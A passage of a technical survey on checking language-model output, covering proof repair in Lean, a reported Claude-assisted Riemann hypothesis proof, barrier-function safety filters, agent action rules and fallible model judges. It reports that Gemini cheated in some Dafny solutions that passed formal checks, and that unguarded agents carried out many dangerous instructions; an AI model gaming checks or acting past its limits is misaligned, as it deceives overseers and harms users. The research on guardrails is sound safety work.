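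The paper gives a simple rule for when to expect a gain. Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds and q the chance that a repair succeeds. If the software makes n attempts and H of them are fresh, the chance of at least one proof is

1 − (1 − p)^H × (1 − q)^(n − H).

This is higher than with fresh attempts alone whenever q is greater than p. With random choice, about 5 of 64 attempts are fresh on average. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.02, the chance of success rises from 47 percent with fresh attempts alone to 71 percent. The rule assumes that q is the same for every failed proof, which is unlikely. The 4/δ theorem, covered in the section on mathematical models of the loop, also assumes a fixed chance of success.

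The results on hard problems fit the rule. The original 32-billion-parameter model failed to solve 38 MiniF2F problems in 64 attempts. After training, fresh attempts solved 4 of these, repair alone solved 5, the random mixture solved 7, and the mixture guided by a second model solved 10. The numbers are small, but they suggest that repair and fresh attempts work best together.

*OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model on repairs. The prompts contain the latest failed proof, the proof checker's messages about it, and similar proofs from a library. Removing the repair rounds lowered the success rate from 93.3 to 88.4 percent on MiniF2F and from 11.3 to 7.0 percent on Putnam problems. This comparison overstates the benefit of repair, because the version without it also made fewer attempts.

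A second test corrects for this by fixing the total number of attempts and varying how many belong to the same chain of repairs. On four of the five problem sets, chains of 16 rounds did best once the budget was large enough. On the Putnam problems, where a single chain seldom succeeds, chains of 8 rounds did slightly better than chains of 16 (11.3 percent versus 10.7 percent). Training can therefore make repair better than fresh attempts, at least when the budget is measured in attempts rather than tokens.

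### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of a proof assistant so far came in November 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" its human partner near the end.

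The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for people to check by reading. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Volunteers used Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, two of which, con-leche and con-ron, are formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checkers on an exported copy that cannot run code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

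unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without an error and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they depend on no extra assumptions.

Mathematicians soon shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines, as Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. That is less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, published a draft explaining the proof's methods to help colleagues understand it, according to unwire.hk. The proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

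The result shows that a proof assistant can be used to accept or reject work on this scale. It is not evidence for or against repair, because it involves no comparison with fresh attempts and doesn't isolate the effect of Lean's error messages.

### From the formal statement to the intended one

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem at the top of the file. It cannot confirm that this theorem correctly states the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. People have to check that, and the formal wording can be misleading. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers, because these have no negative values. A theorem that uses the wrong type of number may therefore be true but mean something different from the original problem.

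This check was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short, even though the proof is enormous. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 may look odd because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

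The statement also predated the proof. Loeffler and Stoll had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adapted it to suit Alpöge's argument. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the new theorem matched the statement. According to HeadTopics's *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Sutherland also checked whether the result implies other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This check would probably have exposed a mistake in the definition.

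A specification for software is often harder to get right, because it may have many parts and no established wording. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

AlgoVeri found that 55.8 percent of Gemini's Dafny solutions passed the formal check, but only 40.3 percent also passed a review by a language model. Gemini cheated in some of the rejected solutions, and in others it used a simpler algorithm than the task asked for. The reviewing model can also make mistakes, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

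Errors also occur in specifications that people have tested. AlgoVeri cites a report by the company Harmonic that 10 percent of the specifications in Verina, another benchmark, contain errors. Experts wrote and reviewed AlgoVeri's own specifications by hand. For some of the hardest tasks, they also proved that each clause is free of contradictions and that removing any clause would allow unintended behavior. These proofs show that every clause is necessary, but they can't detect a missing requirement.

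## Safety rules enforced while a system runs

A loop that writes proofs or product descriptions can discard a bad draft with little harm, because a draft has no effect until the software releases it. Other violations do harm immediately. A reader cannot unsee an abusive message, and an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) may not be able to recover a payment it has sent. To prevent such violations, the verifier has to check each token or action before it takes effect.

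### Barrier functions

Control engineers protect cars and robots with a safety filter. *Large Language Models in the Loop* explains that a driver or program proposes a command, and the filter changes it only as much as needed to keep the system safe. The filter needs a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus one meter.

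A rule that only required h to stay above zero would let the car approach the obstacle at full speed until it was too late to brake. A control barrier function also limits how fast h can fall. At each step,

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now),

where γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.2 and h = 1, the next value must be at least 0.8. If h falls to 0.8, the value after that must be at least 0.64, and then 0.512. The limit approaches zero but never crosses it, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one. With γ = 0, h may never fall, and with γ = 1, the rule only requires h to be at least zero.

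The guarantee holds only if at least one command is permitted at every step. For example, a fast car that is already too close to a wall may have no permitted command.

### Blocking tokens with a classifier

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies this rule to text. The state is the unfinished text and the command is the next token. A classifier estimates how likely the text is to be positive, neutral or negative, and h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. If the scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, h is 0.5, and with γ = 0.2 the filter blocks every token that would lower h below 0.4. The model then chooses among the permitted tokens, as in constrained decoding with a grammar.

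In the first experiment, Llama 3 8B continued a single opening sentence. A filter that only required h ≥ 0 blocked an average of 210 tokens per text, while the barrier rule blocked 138 with γ = 0.8 and 162 with γ = 0.3. Miyaoka and Inoue concluded that the barrier rule achieves the goal with fewer interventions.

Miyaoka and Inoue's larger follow-up, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), does not support this. It used 50 openings, and GPT-5-mini rated the results from 0 to 1. The paper defines γ the other way round, so the table converts its values.

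| Filter | Tokens blocked per text | Naturalness | Positivity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 1 (only h ≥ 0) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 0 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

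Between γ = 0.2 and γ = 1, the ratings hardly change and the number of blocked tokens doesn't rise or fall steadily. These results give little reason to prefer the barrier rule to the simpler test.

The results also show that the guarantee covers only the classifier's score. The filter keeps that score positive, but for most settings GPT-5-mini rated the filtered texts only modestly more positive than unfiltered ones. At γ = 0, positivity rose much further, but the text could degenerate. One continuation of "I agree with you on" ended in a string of hashtags that included "#lovely" and "#fun". A classifier can score such text highly even if readers wouldn't want it.

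The classifier's developers trained it on whole texts, so it may also misjudge fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter could block at "clumsy". They therefore tested a version that checks three tokens at a time. The filter helped most when the software drew few candidates per step. When the software drew two and kept the higher-scoring one, 30 percent of the texts were non-positive, compared with none when it used the filter. With five candidates, neither method produced any non-positive texts.

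### Barriers inside the model

Running a classifier on many possible next tokens takes time. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the barrier to the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing each token. It uses small neural networks trained to distinguish the hidden states of safe replies from those of unsafe ones. When a state falls on the unsafe side during generation, a formula gives the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier rule. Each correction took 2.4 milliseconds.

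One experiment with Qwen2-1.5B used 14 barriers, each trained for a different kind of harm. The model gave harmful replies 22.77 percent of the time without a barrier, 4.74 percent on average with a single barrier, and 0.86 percent with all 14 combined. An automated classifier counted the harmful replies, so these figures also depend on its accuracy.

The effect on other tasks varied. In a separate test with four models, three lost fewer than two points, if any, on school math problems, but Qwen2-1.5B's score fell from 24.94 to 12.95 percent. It scored about 13 percent even at the weakest correction strength. Stronger corrections did more damage. At the strongest setting, the model refused 77 percent of harmless requests, up from 28 percent without the barrier, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 55.7 to 37.8 percent.

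Tran and colleagues prove that the correction moves hidden states toward the learned safe region, under assumptions about how those states change over one step. They state that the guarantee depends on whether the barriers capture the intended meaning of safety and applies to hidden states rather than generated text.

A safety margin can absorb some error in the score. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* describes a barrier filter that controls only the first token's internal representation. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a margin to a filter of this kind in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. Suppose the filter uses a smooth approximation of a toxicity classifier and keeps h at 0.1 or more. If the approximation is never off by more than 0.04, the original classifier's h stays at 0.06 or more. The same argument would cover actual harm only if someone could bound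 the difference between a toxicity score and harm for every possible text.

Singh and colleagues tested their filter on a toy model with two tokens. In 150 runs, the score never crossed the toxicity limit, but in 1.3 percent of runs it entered the margin before the limit, which their theorem rules out. They suspect this happened because the theorem assumes continuous correction, while the software corrects at intervals. They also note that their guarantees cover the mathematical model and its score, not the behavior of a deployed language model.

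A text can also become harmful gradually, so the last token is the wrong place to intervene. *RBCBF* describes a method that adds up the risk over the unfinished text, returns to the step where intervention would help most, and applies the barrier there.

### Replacing a dangerous action

A chatbot can usually refuse safely, but a car that stops steering as it approaches an obstacle will crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built ReGuard, a filter that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

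ReGuard combines a monitor with a fallback policy, which chooses actions purely for safety. The monitor estimates how close the system would come to failure if it did its best to avoid failure from then on. A negative value means failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

In one of the tests, a shopping agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout, and it can remove only a few items. Suppose the cart totals $82 and the agent can remove two more items. The two most expensive cost $20 and $15, and the rest cost $5 or less. Removing those two brings the total to $47. If the agent removes a $5 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $57, which is $7 over budget. A check that looked only at the next step would approve removing either the $20 item or a $5 item, because both lower the total. An accurate monitor would give the $5 choice a value of −7,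 and the filter would remove the $20 item instead.

Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train ReGuard, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, in a simulator that reports the distance to failure. Their main test was driving a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of its surroundings. The table shows the results when each model chose every action.

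| Model | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with the exact state of the simulation | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's judgments of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

They then used ReGuard as a filter on three other models and compared it with a guard that could only stop the car. The stopping guard had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation before the crash, but the cars reached the goal no more often than without a guard. ReGuard had the highest success rate for all three models, so in this test the filter improved task performance. Giving the stopping guard a fallback policy hardly helped, because the guard's monitor recognized only actions that would cause an immediate crash, and by then the fallback could not prevent it.

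ReGuard's own monitor was too permissive. It accepted 44 percent of the actions from which its fallback policy could not recover, and rejected only about 1 percent of the actions that left a way to recover.

The other tests provide weaker evidence. In the shopping test, ReGuard kept 7 of 8 carts within budget, compared with 5 for the same small model before training. GPT-4o also kept 7 within budget, without special training. In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, and the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. With a driver who followed only urgent advice, it fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent. But ReGuard received the correct action in advance, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could choose the right action.

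The method needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and few office or web tasks have one. *SafePred* (2026) instead uses a language model to predict the consequences of a computer-using agent's actions. Its failures show that such a filter is limited by the model's reasoning and the written safety policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that even a correct prediction may not change what the agent does. If the agent makes the final decision, a warning is only feedback that it may fail to act on, as models did with correct hints about math problems.

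### Rules for an agent's actions

Many safety rules need no prediction. A shop may want its customer-service agent to issue refunds of up to $100 and leave larger ones to a person. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. A refund limit could look like this:

```
rule @refund_limit
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    amount_over_limit
enforce
    user_inspection
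end
```

The rule triggers when the agent tries to use the refund tool. The software pauses the call and runs the check, an ordinary function that compares the amount with $100. If the agent proposes $180, the function returns "true" and the software asks a person for approval. A rule can also stop the task, run a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it broke and ask for a different action. The last option is a repair loop, except that the rejected action never takes effect.

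The rule applies only to actions that match its trigger, and it tests only what its check specifies. Two $90 refunds to the same customer would both pass. AgentSpec's checks can read the agent's earlier actions, so the developer could limit the total per customer instead. The developer would still need a separate rule for store credit that the agent issues through another tool.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on household tasks for robots. The agent carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous instructions without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent when the rules were added. One rule, which allowed the robot to pour liquid only onto listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of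 risk that they tested, so the results don't show whether rules can block unforeseen hazards as well as known ones.

The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky programming requests, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless. Most of the 89 unflagged programs belonged to two categories in which, on inspection, the agent had not written the requested fault. The checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agent took about 25 seconds per task.

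Writing rules by hand takes work, so Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 to write them from safety guidelines in ordinary language. For the household robot, 95.56 percent of the actions that o1's rules blocked were dangerous, but the rules blocked only 70.96 percent of the dangerous actions. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 95.56 percent as the share of dangerous cases blocked, which is inconsistent with the 70.96 percent figure.) One guideline warned against pouring liquids when the result would be unsafe, but o1's rule banned all pouring, including watering plants. Another rule did not treat putting a kettle full of wine on the stove as unsafe. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

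### Policies translated into logic

Some systems translate a whole written policy into logic, so that a solver can check replies or actions against it. Suppose a shop's policy is that refunds over $100 need a manager's approval unless the item arrived damaged. In logic, the shop allows a refund if

amount ≤ 100 or approved or damaged.

If a chatbot promises $150 for an undamaged item without approval, a language model translates the promise into amount = 150, approved = false and damaged = false. The solver finds that none of the three conditions for allowing the promise holds, so the software blocks the reply. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains models to translate chatbot questions and answers into SMT-LIB, a standard language for such solvers. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a language of if-then rules,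 to control agents' actions.

As with Lean, the check itself can be reliable while the formal statement is wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* names three kinds of translation error. Applied to the refund policy, they would have these effects:

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing clause | No exception for damaged items | Blocks a permitted refund |
| Invented rule | One refund per customer | Blocks a permitted second refund |
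| Misstated condition | Limit of $1,000 instead of $100 | Allows a forbidden refund of $500 |

The paper recommends checking that every written requirement has at least one formal rule, and using software to search for contradictions and redundant rules. These checks could find a missing requirement, but they would not catch a limit of $1,000, because the rule exists and doesn't contradict any other rule.

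*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports high error rates for translating descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. More than 96 percent of the translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent had the right meaning. Constrained decoding can do little about this, since it mainly prevents syntax errors. The rates may differ for company policies.

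The accuracy of translation into logic also depends on the style of the source text. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 translated artificial texts built from clear templates accurately, but were much less accurate on texts that people had prepared, in which the wording varied more and the logic was often implicit. A refund policy written by a lawyer may be closer to the templates than a customer's complaint is.

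Software can check a translation by testing whether it is equivalent to a correct formula, but a new policy has no such formula. People can review the translated policy once, before the system uses it, but not the translation of every reply. An error in a reply's translation can therefore let a forbidden promise through even when the policy and the solver are both correct.

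## Verifiers that make mistakes

A proof assistant almost never accepts a false proof, but few requirements have a verifier that reliable. Tests miss faults, and language models used as judges pass wrong answers and fail right ones. These mistakes limit what resampling can achieve and can cause a repair loop to damage correct outputs.

### A ceiling that more attempts cannot raise

Suppose a loop samples drafts until the verifier accepts one or N attempts have been made. Let p be the chance that a draft is correct, τ the share of correct drafts that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong drafts that it accepts.

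The chance that a draft is correct and the verifier accepts it is a = τp. The chance that the verifier accepts a draft at all, rightly or wrongly, is s = a + f(1 − p). To succeed on attempt k, the loop must reject the first k − 1 drafts and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Adding this up over attempts 1 to N gives the chance of success:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

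The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted drafts that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one draft, which approaches 1 as N grows. The chance of success therefore never exceeds a/s. The table uses τ = 0.95 and f = 0.10.

| Attempts allowed | p = 0.30 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 26.2% |
| 50 | 80.3% | 33.3% |
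| No limit | 80.3% | 33.3% |

The same verifier is far less useful on the harder task. Out of 1,000 drafts with p = 0.05, it accepts about 48 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so two out of three accepted drafts are wrong. Accepting every correct draft would raise the share of accepted drafts that are correct to only 34.5 percent, while cutting f from 0.10 to 0.01 would raise it to 83 percent. With a sound verifier, f is 0 and every accepted draft is correct, although false rejections still slow the loop down.

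*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the formula for a system that generates N drafts and picks one of the accepted ones at random. This is equivalent to taking the first accepted draft, because the order of independent drafts doesn't matter. The formula applies to one task at a time. Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, so applying it to an average success rate overstates what more attempts can achieve, as it did for GPT-4's graph colorings. For Llama 3 8B on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, using the average rate gives an estimate of 96 percent solved in ten attempts, but using each problem's own rate gives 61 percent.

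### Evidence from programs and tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already described the limit. It used two sets of short Python tasks, with the simple tests that come with them as the verifier and much larger test sets to decide whether an accepted program was really correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. A weak model cannot catch up with a strong one by resampling, even with unlimited attempts, if the strong model's success rate on a single attempt is higher than the share of the weak model's accepted programs that are correct.

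Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong programs. A correct program earned 1 point, an accepted wrong one lost a set number of points, and accepting no program scored 0. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though the calculation ignored computing time. Extra attempts go to tasks the model has not yet solved, and on those an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is not to use the model at all. The best limit varied between models, and for some it was much higher when the penalty was small.

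Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite pattern. The share of wrong programs that pass the simple tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a replication of the 2024 result, but the two findings concern different rates. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 5 percent of the time, a strong model does so 90 percent of the time, and every correct program passes. With Iyengar's two rates, 22 percent of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger fraction of them pass.

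A false acceptance rate depends on both the verifier and the generator, so a developer who changes the generator has to measure it again. If the verifier gives a score, adjusting the threshold may be enough to correct for the change, but a test suite has no threshold to adjust. Of 19 reward models (models trained to score answers), 16 passed wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the thresholds so that 90 percent of each generator's correct answers passed.

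Iyengar turned the formula into a method for dividing a budget between drafts and verification. The data came from public collections of answers by 26 models on math, science and programming tasks, with verdicts from tests, model judges and reward models. The method first runs a pilot on half of the tasks, usually with 32 drafts per task whose correctness is already known. It uses these to estimate how p, τ and f vary between tasks, then predicts the success of each combination of generator, number of drafts and number of verifier calls. On the other half of the tasks, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

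The best way to select an answer also varied by benchmark. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for an answer picked from those that judges had accepted. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent for an answer accepted by a single judge.

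### Judges that share their mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce false acceptances, but only if the judges don't all accept the same wrong answers. If three judges each accept 10 percent of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, the majority accepts only 2.8 percent. If all three accept the same wrong answers, the majority still accepts 10 percent.

Model judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers that Llama 3.1 70B gave to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges.

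Researchers summarize this overlap as a number of effective votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A panel of n judges is worth n independent votes if the correlation between judges (ρ) is 0, but only one vote if it is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labeling, 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.36, or about 2.8 votes.

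Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so changing the family helped more than changing the prompt. But 0.34 is still high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges, although the panel in *SynthAVE* still did better than any of its members.

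A majority vote can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, because it strengthens whatever most judges believe about an answer. If most wrong answers fool most judges, a majority accepts more wrong answers than a single judge does, though it may also accept more correct ones. Iyengar proves that a majority lowers the ceiling a/s exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances.

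In an example from the paper, 40 percent of the answers are correct. A judge always accepts 90 percent of these and always rejects the other 10 percent, so voting changes nothing for them. Of the wrong answers, 60 percent each have a 75 percent chance of fooling a judge, and the rest each have a 5 percent chance. A single judge accepts 47 percent of the wrong answers, but a majority vote among many judges accepts 60 percent, because it almost always accepts those that fool most judges. Voting therefore lowers the ceiling from 56 to 50 percent.

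The next table shows what happened in the real data when nine judge calls replaced one.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Multiplied by 1.05 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Multiplied by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.07 |
| Ceiling on individual tasks | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
| Change in success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

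The vote did almost no harm on MATH-500, but it didn't help, and it used nine times as many calls. On GPQA, more calls were not always the best use of the budget. When Iyengar counted a judge call the same as a new draft, always making nine calls did 3.8 points worse than the best division of the budget, and always making one call did 2.6 points worse.

### Correct outputs that the verifier rejects

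A false rejection does more harm when the system has no other attempt to use. Iyengar also analyzed a coding agent's fixes for SWE-bench bugs, with a language model as the verifier. With only one fix per bug, rejecting fixes that the verifier scored below 0.5 lowered the share of solved bugs from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. Strict thresholds became worthwhile at about four attempts per bug.

*ORSMT* measures false rejection on optimization problems, such as assigning five construction companies to five stores at the lowest total cost. A language model writes a mathematical description of the problem and a program to solve it. The two should be equivalent, but they can be equivalent even when they look very different. The study collected 18,204 outputs from six generators. An exact solver proved the description and the program equivalent in 7,867 of them and inconsistent in 1,905. The study then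 ran two existing verifiers on these pairs. Opt-Verifier asks a language model to judge the structure, while ReLoop runs the program and examines its behavior.

| Verifier | Inconsistent pairs flagged | Equivalent pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-Verifier, structure check | 1,656 of 1,905 (86.9%) | 4,576 of 7,867 (58.2%) |
| ReLoop, execution check | 181 of 1,897 (9.5%) | 29 of 7,859 (0.4%) |

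Opt-Verifier flags most of the inconsistent pairs but also more than half of the equivalent ones, while ReLoop rarely flags either kind, so neither verifier is better on both.

The 58.2 percent may overstate Opt-Verifier's false rejections. A description and a program can agree with each other but both misrepresent the original problem, so some objections to equivalent pairs may be justified. Only 4,588 of the equivalent pairs also produced the right answer. Even if Opt-Verifier flagged all 3,279 of the others, it must also have flagged at least 1,297 pairs with the right answer, or 28 percent of them. A few of those pairs may have produced the right answer despite a wrong description, but most of the flags on them were probably mistakes.

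After repairs based on Opt-Verifier's feedback, the share of outputs whose description and program matched fell from 43.2 to 25.3 percent. The repairs also made 511 of the 4,931 initially correct answers wrong, but they corrected 2,650 others, so the number of correct answers rose to 7,070. A verifier with many false rejections can therefore still improve a weak generator's average, because most of the original answers were wrong and repairs could not make them worse.

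The wording of a check can move a model judge's judgments from one extreme to the other. *ORSMT* had a model judge compare 1,452 solutions with the original problems using two prompts. One prompt asked for a single overall judgment, and the other asked the judge to check every constraint and variable.

| Review | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | 11 of 576 (1.9%) | 9 of 876 (1.0%) |
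| Line by line | 410 of 576 (71.2%) | 373 of 876 (42.6%) |

The detailed review was still useful, because the system adopted a revision only if it passed the solver's checks and a second review. It adopted 231 revisions, and the number of correct answers among these outputs rose from 134 to 174.

### When another repair does more harm than good

After a rejection, a repair loop has to decide whether to trust the verdict. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule for this decision. Let b be the probability that the current draft is correct, α the chance that a repair fixes a wrong draft, and β the chance that a repair damages a correct one. One more repair changes the probability of a correct draft by

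(1 − b)α − bβ.

The first term is the expected gain from fixing a wrong draft, and the second is the expected loss from damaging a correct one. Repair is worthwhile only when b is below α / (α + β). A sound and complete verifier makes this rule trivial, since b is 1 after an acceptance and 0 after a rejection.

The boundary varies greatly between the paper's settings. In one, repair fixed 42.3 percent of wrong drafts and damaged 2.0 percent of correct ones, so the boundary was 95 percent. In another, repair fixed 32.0 percent and damaged 78.6 percent, so the boundary was 29 percent. A draft with a 60 percent chance of being correct should go back for repair in the first setting but not in the second.

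To estimate b, the software runs the verifier on the same draft eight times and applies Bayes' rule to the verdicts. In the second setting, 70 percent of first drafts were correct. The verifier accepted a wrong draft 36.4 percent of the time and rejected a correct one 17.7 percent of the time. If five of the eight verdicts are positive, b is 75 percent and the loop releases the draft. If four are positive, b is 27 percent, just below the boundary, and the loop repairs the draft. For first drafts in this setting, the loop therefore makes the same decisions as a majority vote.

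The calculation treats the eight verdicts as independent, which Wu, Shen and colleagues describe as an approximation. A model that misjudges a draft once is likely to misjudge it again, which would make the estimate of b too confident.

Most of the tests deliberately made repair harmful. The repair model received a corrupted copy of the problem, while the verifier received the original. In one example, a charge for "every 10 minutes" became "every 17 minutes". The first draft correctly gave $75 but got only four of the verifier's eight votes. The repair changed the answer to $40, which was correct for the corrupted problem, and the verifier accepted it with six votes.

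The table shows the share of correct final answers on school math problems. The cautious fallback, explained below, is a second method from the same paper.

| Model and setting | No repair | Five repairs | Stopping rule | Cautious fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, normal | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, corrupted | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, corrupted | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
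| Mistral 7B, corrupted | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, corrupted | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The paper's main result is the 60.6-point difference between the stopping rule and five repairs in the second row. Much of that difference comes from an unusually bad baseline, which kept repairing drafts even after the verifier had accepted them. A loop that stopped at the first majority vote in favor scored 69.0 percent, only 3.2 points below the rule. The rule's 2.2-point lead over making no repairs could be due to chance. In the normal setting, where repair usually helped, the rule did 3 points worse than five repairs. The rule is best understood as protection against a harmful repair step, and a developer who knows that repair is harmful can turn that step off.

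The rule failed with Llama because the verifier barely distinguished correct drafts from wrong ones. It accepted 35.8 percent of wrong drafts and 39.1 percent of correct ones. The method estimates these rates without labels, by looking for two groups of drafts with different numbers of positive votes, but here the groups were almost identical. It estimated the false rejection rate at 7.7 percent when the true rate was 60.9 percent, so the loop treated most rejections as valid and repaired correct drafts. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27 percent with 120 drafts to 7.7 percent with 300.

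For such verifiers, the paper recommends the cautious fallback, in which the loop keeps its current best draft unless a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. This prevented the collapse with Llama but reduced the gain in the normal setting. The researchers chose the margin of five after trying values from 0 to 8 on the same results, so it may work less well elsewhere. To decide whether the fallback is necessary, a developer can label a small set of drafts and check whether the verifier accepts correct ones clearly more often than wrong ones.

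In all five settings, the generator also served as the verifier. The rule would work the same way with an external verifier, but the error rates would be different. A better verifier does not make a damaging repair step safe if the loop repairs answers regardless of the verdicts. A fixed sequence of five repairs lowered the success rate from 72.7 to 9.7 percent even with a separately trained verifier that was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

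### Retesting and strengthening verifiers

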